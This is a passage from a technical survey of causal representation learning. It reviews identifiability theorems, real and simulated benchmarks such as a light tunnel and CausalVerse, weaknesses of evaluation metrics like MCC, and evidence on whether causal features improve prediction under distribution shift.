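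If step 1 succeeds, the method finds every arrow and never adds a hidden common cause that does not exist. It can miss a real one if the effects of several hidden causes cancel. For example, if U₁ and U₂ are independent normal variables with equal variance, then U₁ + U₂ and U₁ − U₂ are independent even though they share both causes. The theorem guarantees the complete graph only without such cancellations, and even then the method does not recover the confounders themselves.

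Linearity is a serious restriction. Xu and colleagues tested two versions of the method on simulated data based on a real assembly line, using a score that is 1 when a method finds all the arrows and reports no false ones. With the original nonlinear mechanisms and half of the second station's variables hidden, the versions scored 0.00 and 0.09. When they made the mechanisms linear, the scores rose to 0.51 and 0.15.

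The result does not carry over directly to pixels. If the pixels are an unknown linear mixture of the causal variables, step 1 can at best recover the noise terms. Step 2 then fails because, as in the earlier two-pixel example, a different mixing function can produce the same pixels without the causal arrows. Another method could first recover the causal variables, but most of the theorems for nonlinear mixing functions do not fix the scale on which each variable is measured. They allow a variable to be replaced by its cube, for instance, which would generally make a linear causal relation nonlinear.

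## Do methods with identifiability guarantees work on real images?

The recovery theorems assume unlimited data and training that finds the best possible solution, so a method based on a correct theorem can still fail on real images. To test this, researchers need images whose hidden variables they know, which rules out most photographs. They have mostly tested new methods on synthetic images generated to fit each method's assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a physical device instead.

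### A light tunnel with five known inputs

The device is a long chamber with a light source at one end, two rotating polarising filters and a camera behind them. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the filters. These five inputs serve as the hidden variables that a method has to recover from the camera's images.

The physics is simple. Pixel values are roughly a linear function of the light settings, except where the picture is overexposed. The filters scale the light by a factor proportional to

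cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ is above 0 because the filters never block all the light. Turning both filters by the same amount leaves this factor unchanged, but reflections from their frames form a halo at the edge of the picture that reveals each filter's position. Different inputs therefore give different images, as the theorems require. As a check, Gamella and colleagues trained an ordinary network with the true inputs as labels, and it recovered all five reliably from new images.

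A computer chooses the inputs, so the researchers can impose any causal structure on them, such as making the red light influence the green one. The test therefore examines only the assumptions about the mixing function, which here is a real camera recording real light. It can't show whether real hidden variables follow the causal models in the theorems.

For comparison, they built a simulator, a small neural network that turns the same five inputs into an image. The simulated images look much like the real ones, but the same inputs always produce exactly the same image.

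### Scores for the variables and for the graph

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well a method has recovered the hidden variables:

1. Calculate the correlation between every true variable and every learned coordinate, ignoring the sign.
2. Pair variables with coordinates, one to one, so that the average correlation is as high as possible.
3. Report that average.

An MCC of 1 means that each variable has a coordinate that correlates perfectly with it. A score well above 0 can still mean failure. In the earlier example, A and B are equal mixtures of an animal's size and the ground's colour. Every correlation is 0.71, so the MCC is 0.71 even though the network has recovered neither variable.

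The structural Hamming distance (SHD) between the learned causal graph and the true one is the number of arrows that appear in only one of them. A perfect match scores 0, and a reversed arrow counts twice. Gamella and colleagues followed the method's inventors in keeping as many of the learned arrows as the true graph has, a number that would be unknown in a real application.

### Noise and the interventional method

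Gamella and colleagues first tested the method of Buchholz and colleagues. To meet its assumptions, they generated the inputs from a linear causal model with normally distributed noise, then shifted the average of one input at a time. They trained the method on 60,000 images, with 10,000 from each of the five interventions and 10,000 without any intervention.

| | MCC (1 is perfect) | SHD (0 is perfect) |
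|---|---|---|
| Simulated images | 0.891 | 2.0 |
| Real images | 0.285 | 7.6 |

Since the learned and true graphs have the same number of arrows, each misplaced arrow adds 2 to the SHD. The method therefore got one arrow wrong on the simulated images and an average of almost four wrong on the real ones. Five training runs on the real images produced very different graphs, even though the runs differed only in their random starting points.

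Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise. The light source controls its brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera in complicated ways, and the camera also adds noise. The same inputs therefore produce slightly different images each time, but the method assumes a deterministic mixing function. Buchholz and colleagues' correction for scene-independent noise does not apply because the relative strength of the noise depends on the filters. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the method may lack the statistical power to detect interventions through such noise.

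This explanation is plausible, though the simulated images may differ from the real ones in other fine details. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test it more directly. The noise had not destroyed the information about the inputs, since the network trained with labels could still recover the inputs.

### Two methods that also failed on simulated images

Noise does not explain the other two failures. The second method, published by Dingling Yao and others in 2024, uses several "views" of the same state and should recover the variables that the views share. One view was the camera's image, which depends on all five inputs. Another combined the current drawn by the light source with four light readings, which depend only on the three colours. The last two were readings from sensors that each measure the angle of one filter.

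The method consistently recovered the colours from the image and the light readings, even though the theorem requires those readings to distinguish between different colour settings and they do not always do so. It failed to recover the angles from the image and the angle sensors, although each sensor reports its angle almost exactly. The part of the network that processes images had not learned the angles, though a network with the same architecture learned them easily from labels. The results on simulated images were not clearly better.

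The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences in which the hidden variables change over time, using labels that identify which variable an intervention has changed at each step. Gamella and colleagues trained it on 80,000 consecutive steps and scored it with R², the share of a variable's variation that a given part of the representation predicts. For the part that should contain the variable, R² averaged 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones, but for parts that should not contain it, R² reached about 0.6 in both cases. The inventors of CITRIS had used the true hidden variables to choose among trained models. Gamella and colleagues did not, because those variables are unavailable in practice.

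A method can fail because the data violate its assumptions or because training does not find the solution the theorem describes. For the last two methods, the researchers could not tell these causes apart, and they could not rule out a poor choice of architecture or too little data. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because they had tried a wide range of settings, reproduced earlier synthetic experiments and consulted the inventors of the first two methods. But they tested only three methods, and they favoured those with available code.

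Gamella and colleagues stress that only failure on this test is informative. A general method that can't recover five inputs in a controlled chamber will probably struggle with a street scene or a chest X-ray, while one that succeeds in the chamber may still fail elsewhere.

### CausalVerse

The tunnel is real but visually plain. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses detailed simulated scenes, whose hidden variables and causal graphs come from the simulator. It contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 scenes, which show people in rooms, physical experiments, robots and traffic. Most scenes have between 3 and about 100 hidden variables.

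The main test on still images uses three physical scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light passing from one material into another. The table gives averages over the three scenes. R² measures how well each block of learned coordinates predicts the corresponding block of true variables.

| What the method relies on | MCC | R² for blocks |
|---|---|---|
| True hidden variables as labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
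| Differences between environments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Sparse links between hidden variables | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Several views of the same scene | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |

None of the four methods without labels reached an average MCC of 0.6, but these scores don't refute the theorems. The environment-based method needs at least 2n + 1 environments if n hidden variables change between them, and it had only four. The graphs were not necessarily sparse, and the last two methods are guaranteed only to recover blocks. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments, the environment-based method's MCC improved clearly. When they instead gave it wrong environment labels for the pictures of people in rooms, its R² fell to −6.8. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

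The high R² values for blocks are encouraging, but they don't show that the blocks are separated. If a learned "animal" block also contained everything about the ground, one could still predict the animal from it perfectly, and R² would be 1. A test of separation would also have to show that the animal block predicts the ground no better than the correlation between animal and ground allows.

Scores were lower on videos. Five methods designed for sequences had MCCs of 0.17 to 0.25 on two scenes, one of falling objects and one with a robot. CausalVerse also lacks natural sensor noise, so a method could do well on it and still have the problem that appeared in the light tunnel.

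Some of the shortfall comes from how the methods are trained. In their comparison of causal and traditional representation learning, Li and colleagues kept the causal constraint fixed and changed only the training task. On the ball scene, MCC was 0.48 when the network reconstructed the image, 0.62 when it trained on a contrastive task and 0.38 when it filled in masked parts. On the robot videos, the contrastive task raised MCC from 0.25 to 0.36. The theorems give little guidance on which training task to choose, and Li and colleagues have no theory for choosing one either.

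### High scores for mixed variables

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that the usual scores can mislead. They built representations by hand, so they knew how mixed each one was, and then calculated the scores.

The most relevant failure concerns correlated variables. Suppose a network's two coordinates are 3S + 2C and 2S + 3C, where S is the animal's size and C the ground's colour, both with the same variance. If S and C have a correlation of ρ, the MCC is

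(3 + 2ρ) / √(13 + 12ρ)

This score is 0.83 when the variables are independent and 0.97 when their correlation is 0.8, as between shape and colour in the example of the photographers' habits. The network is the same in both cases, and deleting one coordinate would remove neither the animal nor the ground. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the correlations between the variables approach 1. The score is therefore least able to detect mixing when confounding is strong, which is when separating the variables matters most.

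They found other false successes:

- *Missing variables.* A representation that keeps one of ten variables and discards the rest can score 1, if the average includes only the pairs that were matched.
- *Pure noise.* Random numbers scored 0.83 when there were only twice as many samples as coordinates. With many coordinates to choose from and few samples, some match well by chance.

The MCC can also understate recovery. Under most recovery theorems, a learned coordinate equal to the cube of the true variable counts as perfect recovery, but for a standard normal variable it would score only 0.77, the correlation between the variable and its cube. A network that stores an angle as a sine and a cosine also scores lower, because the MCC compares each variable with a single coordinate.

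These problems do not explain the interventional method's failure on the light tunnel. Correlated inputs would raise its score, and with five coordinates and thousands of images, chance matches hardly matter. The 0.891 on simulated images could be somewhat too high, but the nearly correct graph supports it. For CausalVerse, the MCCs may understate how well some methods did, since a coordinate can depend on its variable nonlinearly.

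Pure noise did not get a high R² in these tests, but R² can't distinguish separated variables from mixtures. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, a 2025 paper, proposes a different kind of score, T-MEX, which uses conditional independence tests to assess whether a representation supports a particular causal analysis. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting several scores along with the score of a random representation. They built their representations by hand, so it is still unclear how often trained networks produce these errors.

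### Robot arms and simulated dominoes

Most later work with the light tunnel has not tried to recover all five inputs from the images without labels. For example, *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the tunnel's numerical sensor readings, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses its images to study prediction under changed conditions.

Robots are a promising application because their motors can carry out the interventions. *ROPES* (Kulkarni, Datta and colleagues, 2025) recovered the joint angles of a robot arm from images, without angle labels, by changing the distribution of one joint's angle at a time. The learned coordinates correlated strongly with the true angles. But the images came from a simulator, and the lighting, background and camera stayed fixed. Real arms usually have joint sensors that can measure the true angles, so the same test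 should be feasible on real photographs.

*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) makes weaker, more realistic assumptions. Its theorem allows each intervention to change several unknown variables at once. It requires at least as many sufficiently different interventions as there are changed variables, and every direct cause of a changed variable must also be among those changed. The method separates the changed variables, as a block, from everything else. If the interventions changed both the animal and the ground, however, the two could stay mixed within the block. The experiments again used a simulated robot. They violated further assumptions of the theorem, such as independence between successive images, but the representation still kept much of the information about the block.

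Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) learned causal graphs from simulated pictures of dominoes, gears and other objects in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) between their graphs and the true ones was 0 in two of eight tasks and ranged from 4 to 9 in the others. However, they trained the image network with the true values of the variables as labels, so it did not have to discover the variables. They also assumed that no common cause was missing.

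### Cells under the microscope

Biologists can intervene on real cells by adding drugs or disabling genes, then photograph the results. Moran and Aragam (2026) use such images as a motivating example in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*. But the interventions may not cover enough variables. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026), which deals with gene activity rather than images, notes that many theorems require every hidden variable to be perturbed, which real experiments rarely do.

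*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more convincing results on real images, obtained without using interventions to recover the variables. The researchers applied linear independent component analysis to the representation of a large network trained to fill in missing parts of cell images. This separated biological differences from batch effects, the technical differences between groups of cells processed separately, and substantially improved predictions on new data.

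The theory assumes that small changes in the hidden variables cause changes of similar size in the image, which excludes many of the distortions that otherwise make it impossible to recover those variables. It also distinguishes *statistical* identifiability, where repeated training gives nearly the same result up to a simple transformation, from *structural* identifiability, where the result matches the true hidden variables. Researchers can check only the statistical kind by training twice on a collection of images, because a network could learn the same mixture of size and colour both times instead of separating them.

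Nelson and colleagues know which batch each cell image came from, but not all the biological variables behind it. Their result is therefore evidence that the method can separate a known nuisance, which is what removing a spurious feature requires, but not that it recovers everything behind the image. The result may also depend on how the laboratory assigned treatments. If one drug went mostly into one batch, biology and batch would be correlated, and a method designed to find independent coordinates could mix them.

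Xu, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Pairwise Interactions from Unstructured Data*, test whether two disabled genes affect the same hidden variable. They do this without recovering the hidden variables, partly because nobody can verify the recovery without knowing the truth. Suppose disabling the first gene makes a particular image twice as likely, and disabling the second makes it three times as likely. If the genes act on separate variables, disabling both should make the image six times as likely. A different result suggests that the genes interact.

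They applied the test to real images of human cells, covering all pairs among 50 genes, and used the results to choose which pairs to examine next. This method found 10 per cent more known interactions than the methods they compared it with. Known interactions provide an outside check that most work on real images lacks. However, the list is incomplete, so a high-scoring pair missing from it could be an error or a discovery.

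## Does reliable prediction require a causal representation?

Most people who use a classifier want correct labels on new images and do not care whether the coordinates of its representation match the hidden variables. Separating those variables has proved difficult on real images, so it matters whether reliable prediction requires it. Two theorems appear to support opposite answers.

### One predictor, many representations

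Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, assume that hidden variables z produce both the image, x = g(z), and the label, which also contains some noise. A predictor uses g⁻¹ to recover the hidden variables from the image, and a function f to turn them into a prediction. The environments include every intervention that fixes all the hidden variables at chosen values. The goal is to minimize the squared error in the worst environment.

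The true rule has the same average error in every environment, equal to the variance of the label's noise, and it is the only predictor that never exceeds this error. If another predictor gives a different answer for even one possible image, some intervention always produces that image, and the predictor's average error is higher under that intervention.

But the representation inside the predictor is not unique. For any invertible map Ψ,

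```
f( g⁻¹(x) )  =  (f ∘ Ψ⁻¹)( (Ψ ∘ g⁻¹)(x) )
```

On the right, the representation mixes the hidden variables and the last step undoes the mixing. Both sides give the same prediction for every image, so even perfectly robust predictions cannot show which representation produced them.

Suppose the label is an animal's weight, which depends on its size S but not on the ground's colour C. The earlier mixtures A = (S + C)/√2 and B = (C − S)/√2 both contain C, but a last layer that computes (A − B)/√2 recovers S exactly because C cancels. For the same reason, retraining only the last layer can make a classifier robust even though the features stay mixed in the representation.

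Assuming that the label is linear in the hidden variables does little to identify them. If the weight equals the size plus noise and the last layer is linear, one direction of the representation must be linear in the size. The rest can be any function that keeps the representation invertible, such as C³ or C + S². Bing and colleagues point out that every hidden variable would need such a constraint, for example from having as many labels as variables.

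They conclude that the ambiguity is harmless if the goal is prediction. Finding the robust predictor is harder, because their proof relies on infinitely many environments and interventions of any strength. With only a few environments, methods such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can still rely on an unstable feature.

### Causal columns in sixteen tables

A predictor could also do without separated variables and still benefit from using only causal features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Their data are tables with named columns, not images, so they could consult existing research about what each column causes. They compared three nested sets of features:

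- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the label, and the reverse is hard to argue.
- *Arguably causal* features include these and any others that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them.
- *All* features include effects of the label and everything else in the table.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for their main results. They chose the settings on data from the training environments, then tested the models in a new environment, such as another group of patients. For diabetes, the causal set contains four features, including education and former smoking. The arguably causal set has 17, including obesity and diet, and the full table has 25, including high blood pressure, which diabetes can cause.

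In all 16 tasks, models trained on all features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training and the new environments. Using only the causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between environments either. In the five tasks with recognised effects of the label, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment. On the eight tasks where the researchers could run IRM and similar methods, these never outperformed ordinary methods trained on the arguably causal features.

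The narrow causal set was at a severe disadvantage, though. It had only five of the 7,491 features in two intensive-care tasks, and in seven of the 16 tasks the models that used it did little more than predict the more common label. These comparisons partly measure how much information the researchers removed. The arguably causal set provides a fairer comparison, and models that used it performed much closer to those that used all the features.

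Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory, because its assumptions probably fail in these tabular datasets. They leave open whether the same holds for images, and mention Beery and colleagues' wildlife photographs as a case where causal methods look promising.

### Why the extra features helped

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked again at three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many features in the causal sets, such as birthplace and race in a task about income, were among those whose relation to the label changed most between environments. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly changed. Either the researchers had misclassified some features or hidden confounders affected them, and in both cases it made sense for a model to use the stable non-causal features.

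To show when the causal features should win, they simulated a label

```
y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise
```

where x is the causal feature, r contains the non-causal ones and s sets the strength and direction of their association with the label. Training data have s = 1. If x and r are independent and everything has variance 1, with a = b = 1 and a single r, the squared errors are:

| | All features | Causal feature only |
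|---|---|---|
| Same association (s = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Half as strong (s = 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| No association (s = 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Reversed (s = −1) | 5 | 2 |

In this example, using the non-causal feature improves prediction as long as its association keeps more than half its strength. The causal predictor therefore does better when a change of environment reverses the association, but not when the change is moderate.

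Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derive a similar condition for test collections: a collection can reveal the benefit of causal features only if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes sufficiently weak in the test environment. Such collections also lack the usual strong correlation between accuracy in the training environment and accuracy in the test environment. Waterbirds and Colored MNIST weaken or reverse the spurious correlation by design, which helps explain why robust methods look so much better there than in Nastl and Hardt's tables.

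Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the problem to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between environments. In the model with bars and coins, biasing the coin H1 changes how often the behaviour T follows images with and without a horizontal bar, so the relation between the horizontal bar, which is the causal feature, and T is not stable. But the vertical bar indicates how the coin landed, so a predictor that uses both bars stays correct. Here the vertical bar, though spurious, makes the predictor more stable, and it does harm only if its relation to the coin no longer holds.

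Their own experiments on benchmark tables give these average accuracies in new environments:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group-robust training | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation (penalises unequal errors across environments) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

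Using all features worked better than using the narrow causal set with every method, but the arguably causal set did slightly better than all features with three of the five methods. The case against causal features is therefore much weaker when the causal set includes the arguably causal ones. These data also do not establish that hidden confounding is the explanation. Reddy and colleagues infer it from changes in the distributions of features and labels, but a change in how the features produce the label could look the same.

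### Agents that adapt to every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to make the best decision after a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. The agent can be a classifier, whose decision is the label it outputs. The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 3 to it. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random.

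The proof reconstructs the causal model from the points at which the agent switches its answer. In the earlier example with farmland and desert, suppose an agent has to name the animal without seeing a picture, but knows that somebody lays turf under whatever animal is there with probability p and otherwise puts a camel in place. Turf does not affect the animal, so the chance of a cow is 0.5p and the best answer is "camel" for every p below 1. An agent that mistook the correlation for an effect would put the chance of a cow when turf is laid at 82 per cent instead of 50. It would switch to "cow" at p = 0.61 and be wrong more often than necessary from there to p = 1.

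If we replace the turf with an intervention that sets the region to farmland, where 90 per cent of the animals are cows, the best agent switches at p = 0.56, because 0.9 × 0.56 is about one half. Someone who observes only this switch can calculate that setting the region to farmland gives a 90 per cent chance of a cow. Richens and Everitt show that someone who asks the agent enough such questions can recover the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the agent's score.

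The theorem makes several demands:

- The agent performs optimally under all mixtures of local interventions on all variables in the environment, including ones it cannot observe.
- The list of variables contains every common cause.
- The best decision depends on how the environment is distributed.
- The decision does not itself change the environment. This fits image classification but excludes a robot that moves objects.

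As in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the exceptions have measure zero. A second theorem shows that if the agent's average score is always close to the best possible, one can still recover an approximate causal model, though weak causal links may be missing. Later work addresses decisions that do change the environment. Judging by its title, one such paper, cited by *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), reaches the same conclusion for that case.

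An ordinary image classifier falls far short of the first condition. A network that stays accurate on new backgrounds in Waterbirds has adapted to changes in one variable, and the theorem does not show that it has a causal model of anything else. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, but less than agents that are robust to more. They also stress that rewarding robustness in training does not guarantee a robust agent, because an agent cannot learn a causal model that its data do not determine.

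### Do the two theorems conflict?

The theorem of Bing and colleagues and that of Richens and Everitt require robustness to different changes. In Bing and colleagues' theorem, nobody intervenes on the label, and the image always reveals all the hidden variables that cause the label, so one fixed rule is best everywhere. In Richens and Everitt's, interventions can change the label or hide some of the agent's inputs. The agent must therefore work out a new rule for each change, and finding the right one requires knowing what causes what.

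They also mean different things by "having learned something causal." Richens and Everitt show that the agent's decisions, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model. Their theorem places no condition on the coordinates inside the network, so an agent that stores the mixtures A and B could still make all the right decisions if its later layers undo the mixing. Reconstructing the causal model from those decisions also requires knowing which variable each intervention changes, so the method does not discover the variables from pixels.

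Richens and Everitt see their result as a justification for causal representation learning. The result justifies learning causal information when an agent has to adapt to many kinds of change, but it does not show that each hidden variable needs its own coordinate.

### Accurate classifiers, wrong effects

Some scientific uses of images require more than accurate labels. For *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024) filmed garden ants to test whether the type of microparticle on an ant affects how much its nestmates groom it. They put one of two types, chosen at random, on one ant in each group of three. This gave 44 usable ten-minute videos. Experts labelled the grooming in all of them, which provided a reference value for the effect.

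In practice, biologists would label a few videos and let a network label the rest. Because treatment was assigned at random, they could then compare average grooming under the two treatments. But the network's errors can still differ between treatments. Suppose the ants groom in 30 per cent of frames with one particle and 20 per cent with the other. If a classifier misses grooming in 5 per cent of the first group's frames and falsely detects it in 5 per cent of the second's, the measured rate will be 25 per cent in both groups. The classifier is 95 per cent accurate, but the estimated effect is zero.

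Cadei and colleagues call the difference between the two average errors the treatment effect bias. When the groups are the same size, an error rate of ε can produce a bias of up to 2ε, as in this example, and the bias can be larger when the sizes differ.

They trained 6,480 models on top of six pretrained image encoders, which they kept frozen. Even among models with a balanced accuracy above 95 per cent, some overestimated or underestimated the effect by as much as half. Three choices made a difference:

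- *Which videos to label.* Labelling random videos generally gave less biased estimates than labelling only those from certain recording sessions or camera positions, especially when there were few labels.
- *Whether to round.* If a model gives every frame a 40 per cent chance of grooming under one treatment and 20 per cent under the other, rounding to yes or no turns both into zero. Rounding increased the bias on average.
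- *How to choose a model.* In a realistic setting with few labels, the model with the best validation accuracy underestimated the effect by 18 per cent. The model with the smallest effect bias on the validation data underestimated it by 11 per cent.

One encoder, trained to fill in missing parts of images, did clearly worse than the others. Cadei and colleagues suspect that it attended to the background rather than the small ants. Its representations also differed most between labelled and unlabelled videos when the split was by camera position, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

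Cadei and colleagues could not use existing methods for causal representation learning, although this looks like a natural application for them. Methods based on interventions would have required them to make the ants groom, and methods based on pairs of images would have required pairs matched by grooming, which the network was supposed to detect. Most existing methods also assume continuous variables, but grooming is binary. The researchers continued this work in *Prediction-powered causal inferences* (2025), which *From Tokens to Policy* (2026) cites alongside the ant study.

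The ant study needs a representation that captures grooming and, ideally, nothing about the camera position. Other studies also need to represent features they are not studying. *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (Nakamura, Breuer and colleagues, 2026) estimates how features of a video affect its audience. Here the cause is in the video itself, and the video's other features can be confounders. Nakamura and colleagues reproduce each video with a generative model and use the model's internal representation to adjust for those features. They could not make this adjustment if the representation kept only the feature of interest. To test such methods, they built a benchmark of 10,000 Super Mario levels played by fixed AI agents, for which they know the true effects.

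### When the variables have to be separate

Li and colleagues argue that a representation needs a constraint when a network can succeed at its training task without one. Their example is a network that predicts the next frame of a video. If the hidden variables in a frame depend only on earlier frames, the network may learn what it needs from the task alone. If they also influence one another within the frame, as the joints of a moving body do, a network can predict the frame well from a mixture of them. The mixture is a problem for predicting what would happen after moving one joint, because nothing in the representation corresponds to that joint alone.

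The same reasoning applies to other tasks:

| Task | What the representation has to contain |
|---|---|
| Label new images from the same source | Any features that predict the label |
| Label images after a spurious correlation reverses | The stable features, in any mixture that the last layer can undo |
| Estimate a treatment's effect on something visible | The outcome, without errors that differ on average between the treatments |
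| Delete or replace the background | The background as a separate block |
| Predict the result of changing one hidden variable | That variable on its own, and how it affects the others |

In Li and colleagues' experiments with a ball on a slope, all six networks kept most of the information about the hidden variables, but none gave each variable a reliable coordinate of its own. R² was at least 0.88 for all six training tasks, while the mean correlation coefficient never exceeded 0.62. The experiments did not test whether separating the variables improves prediction in new environments.
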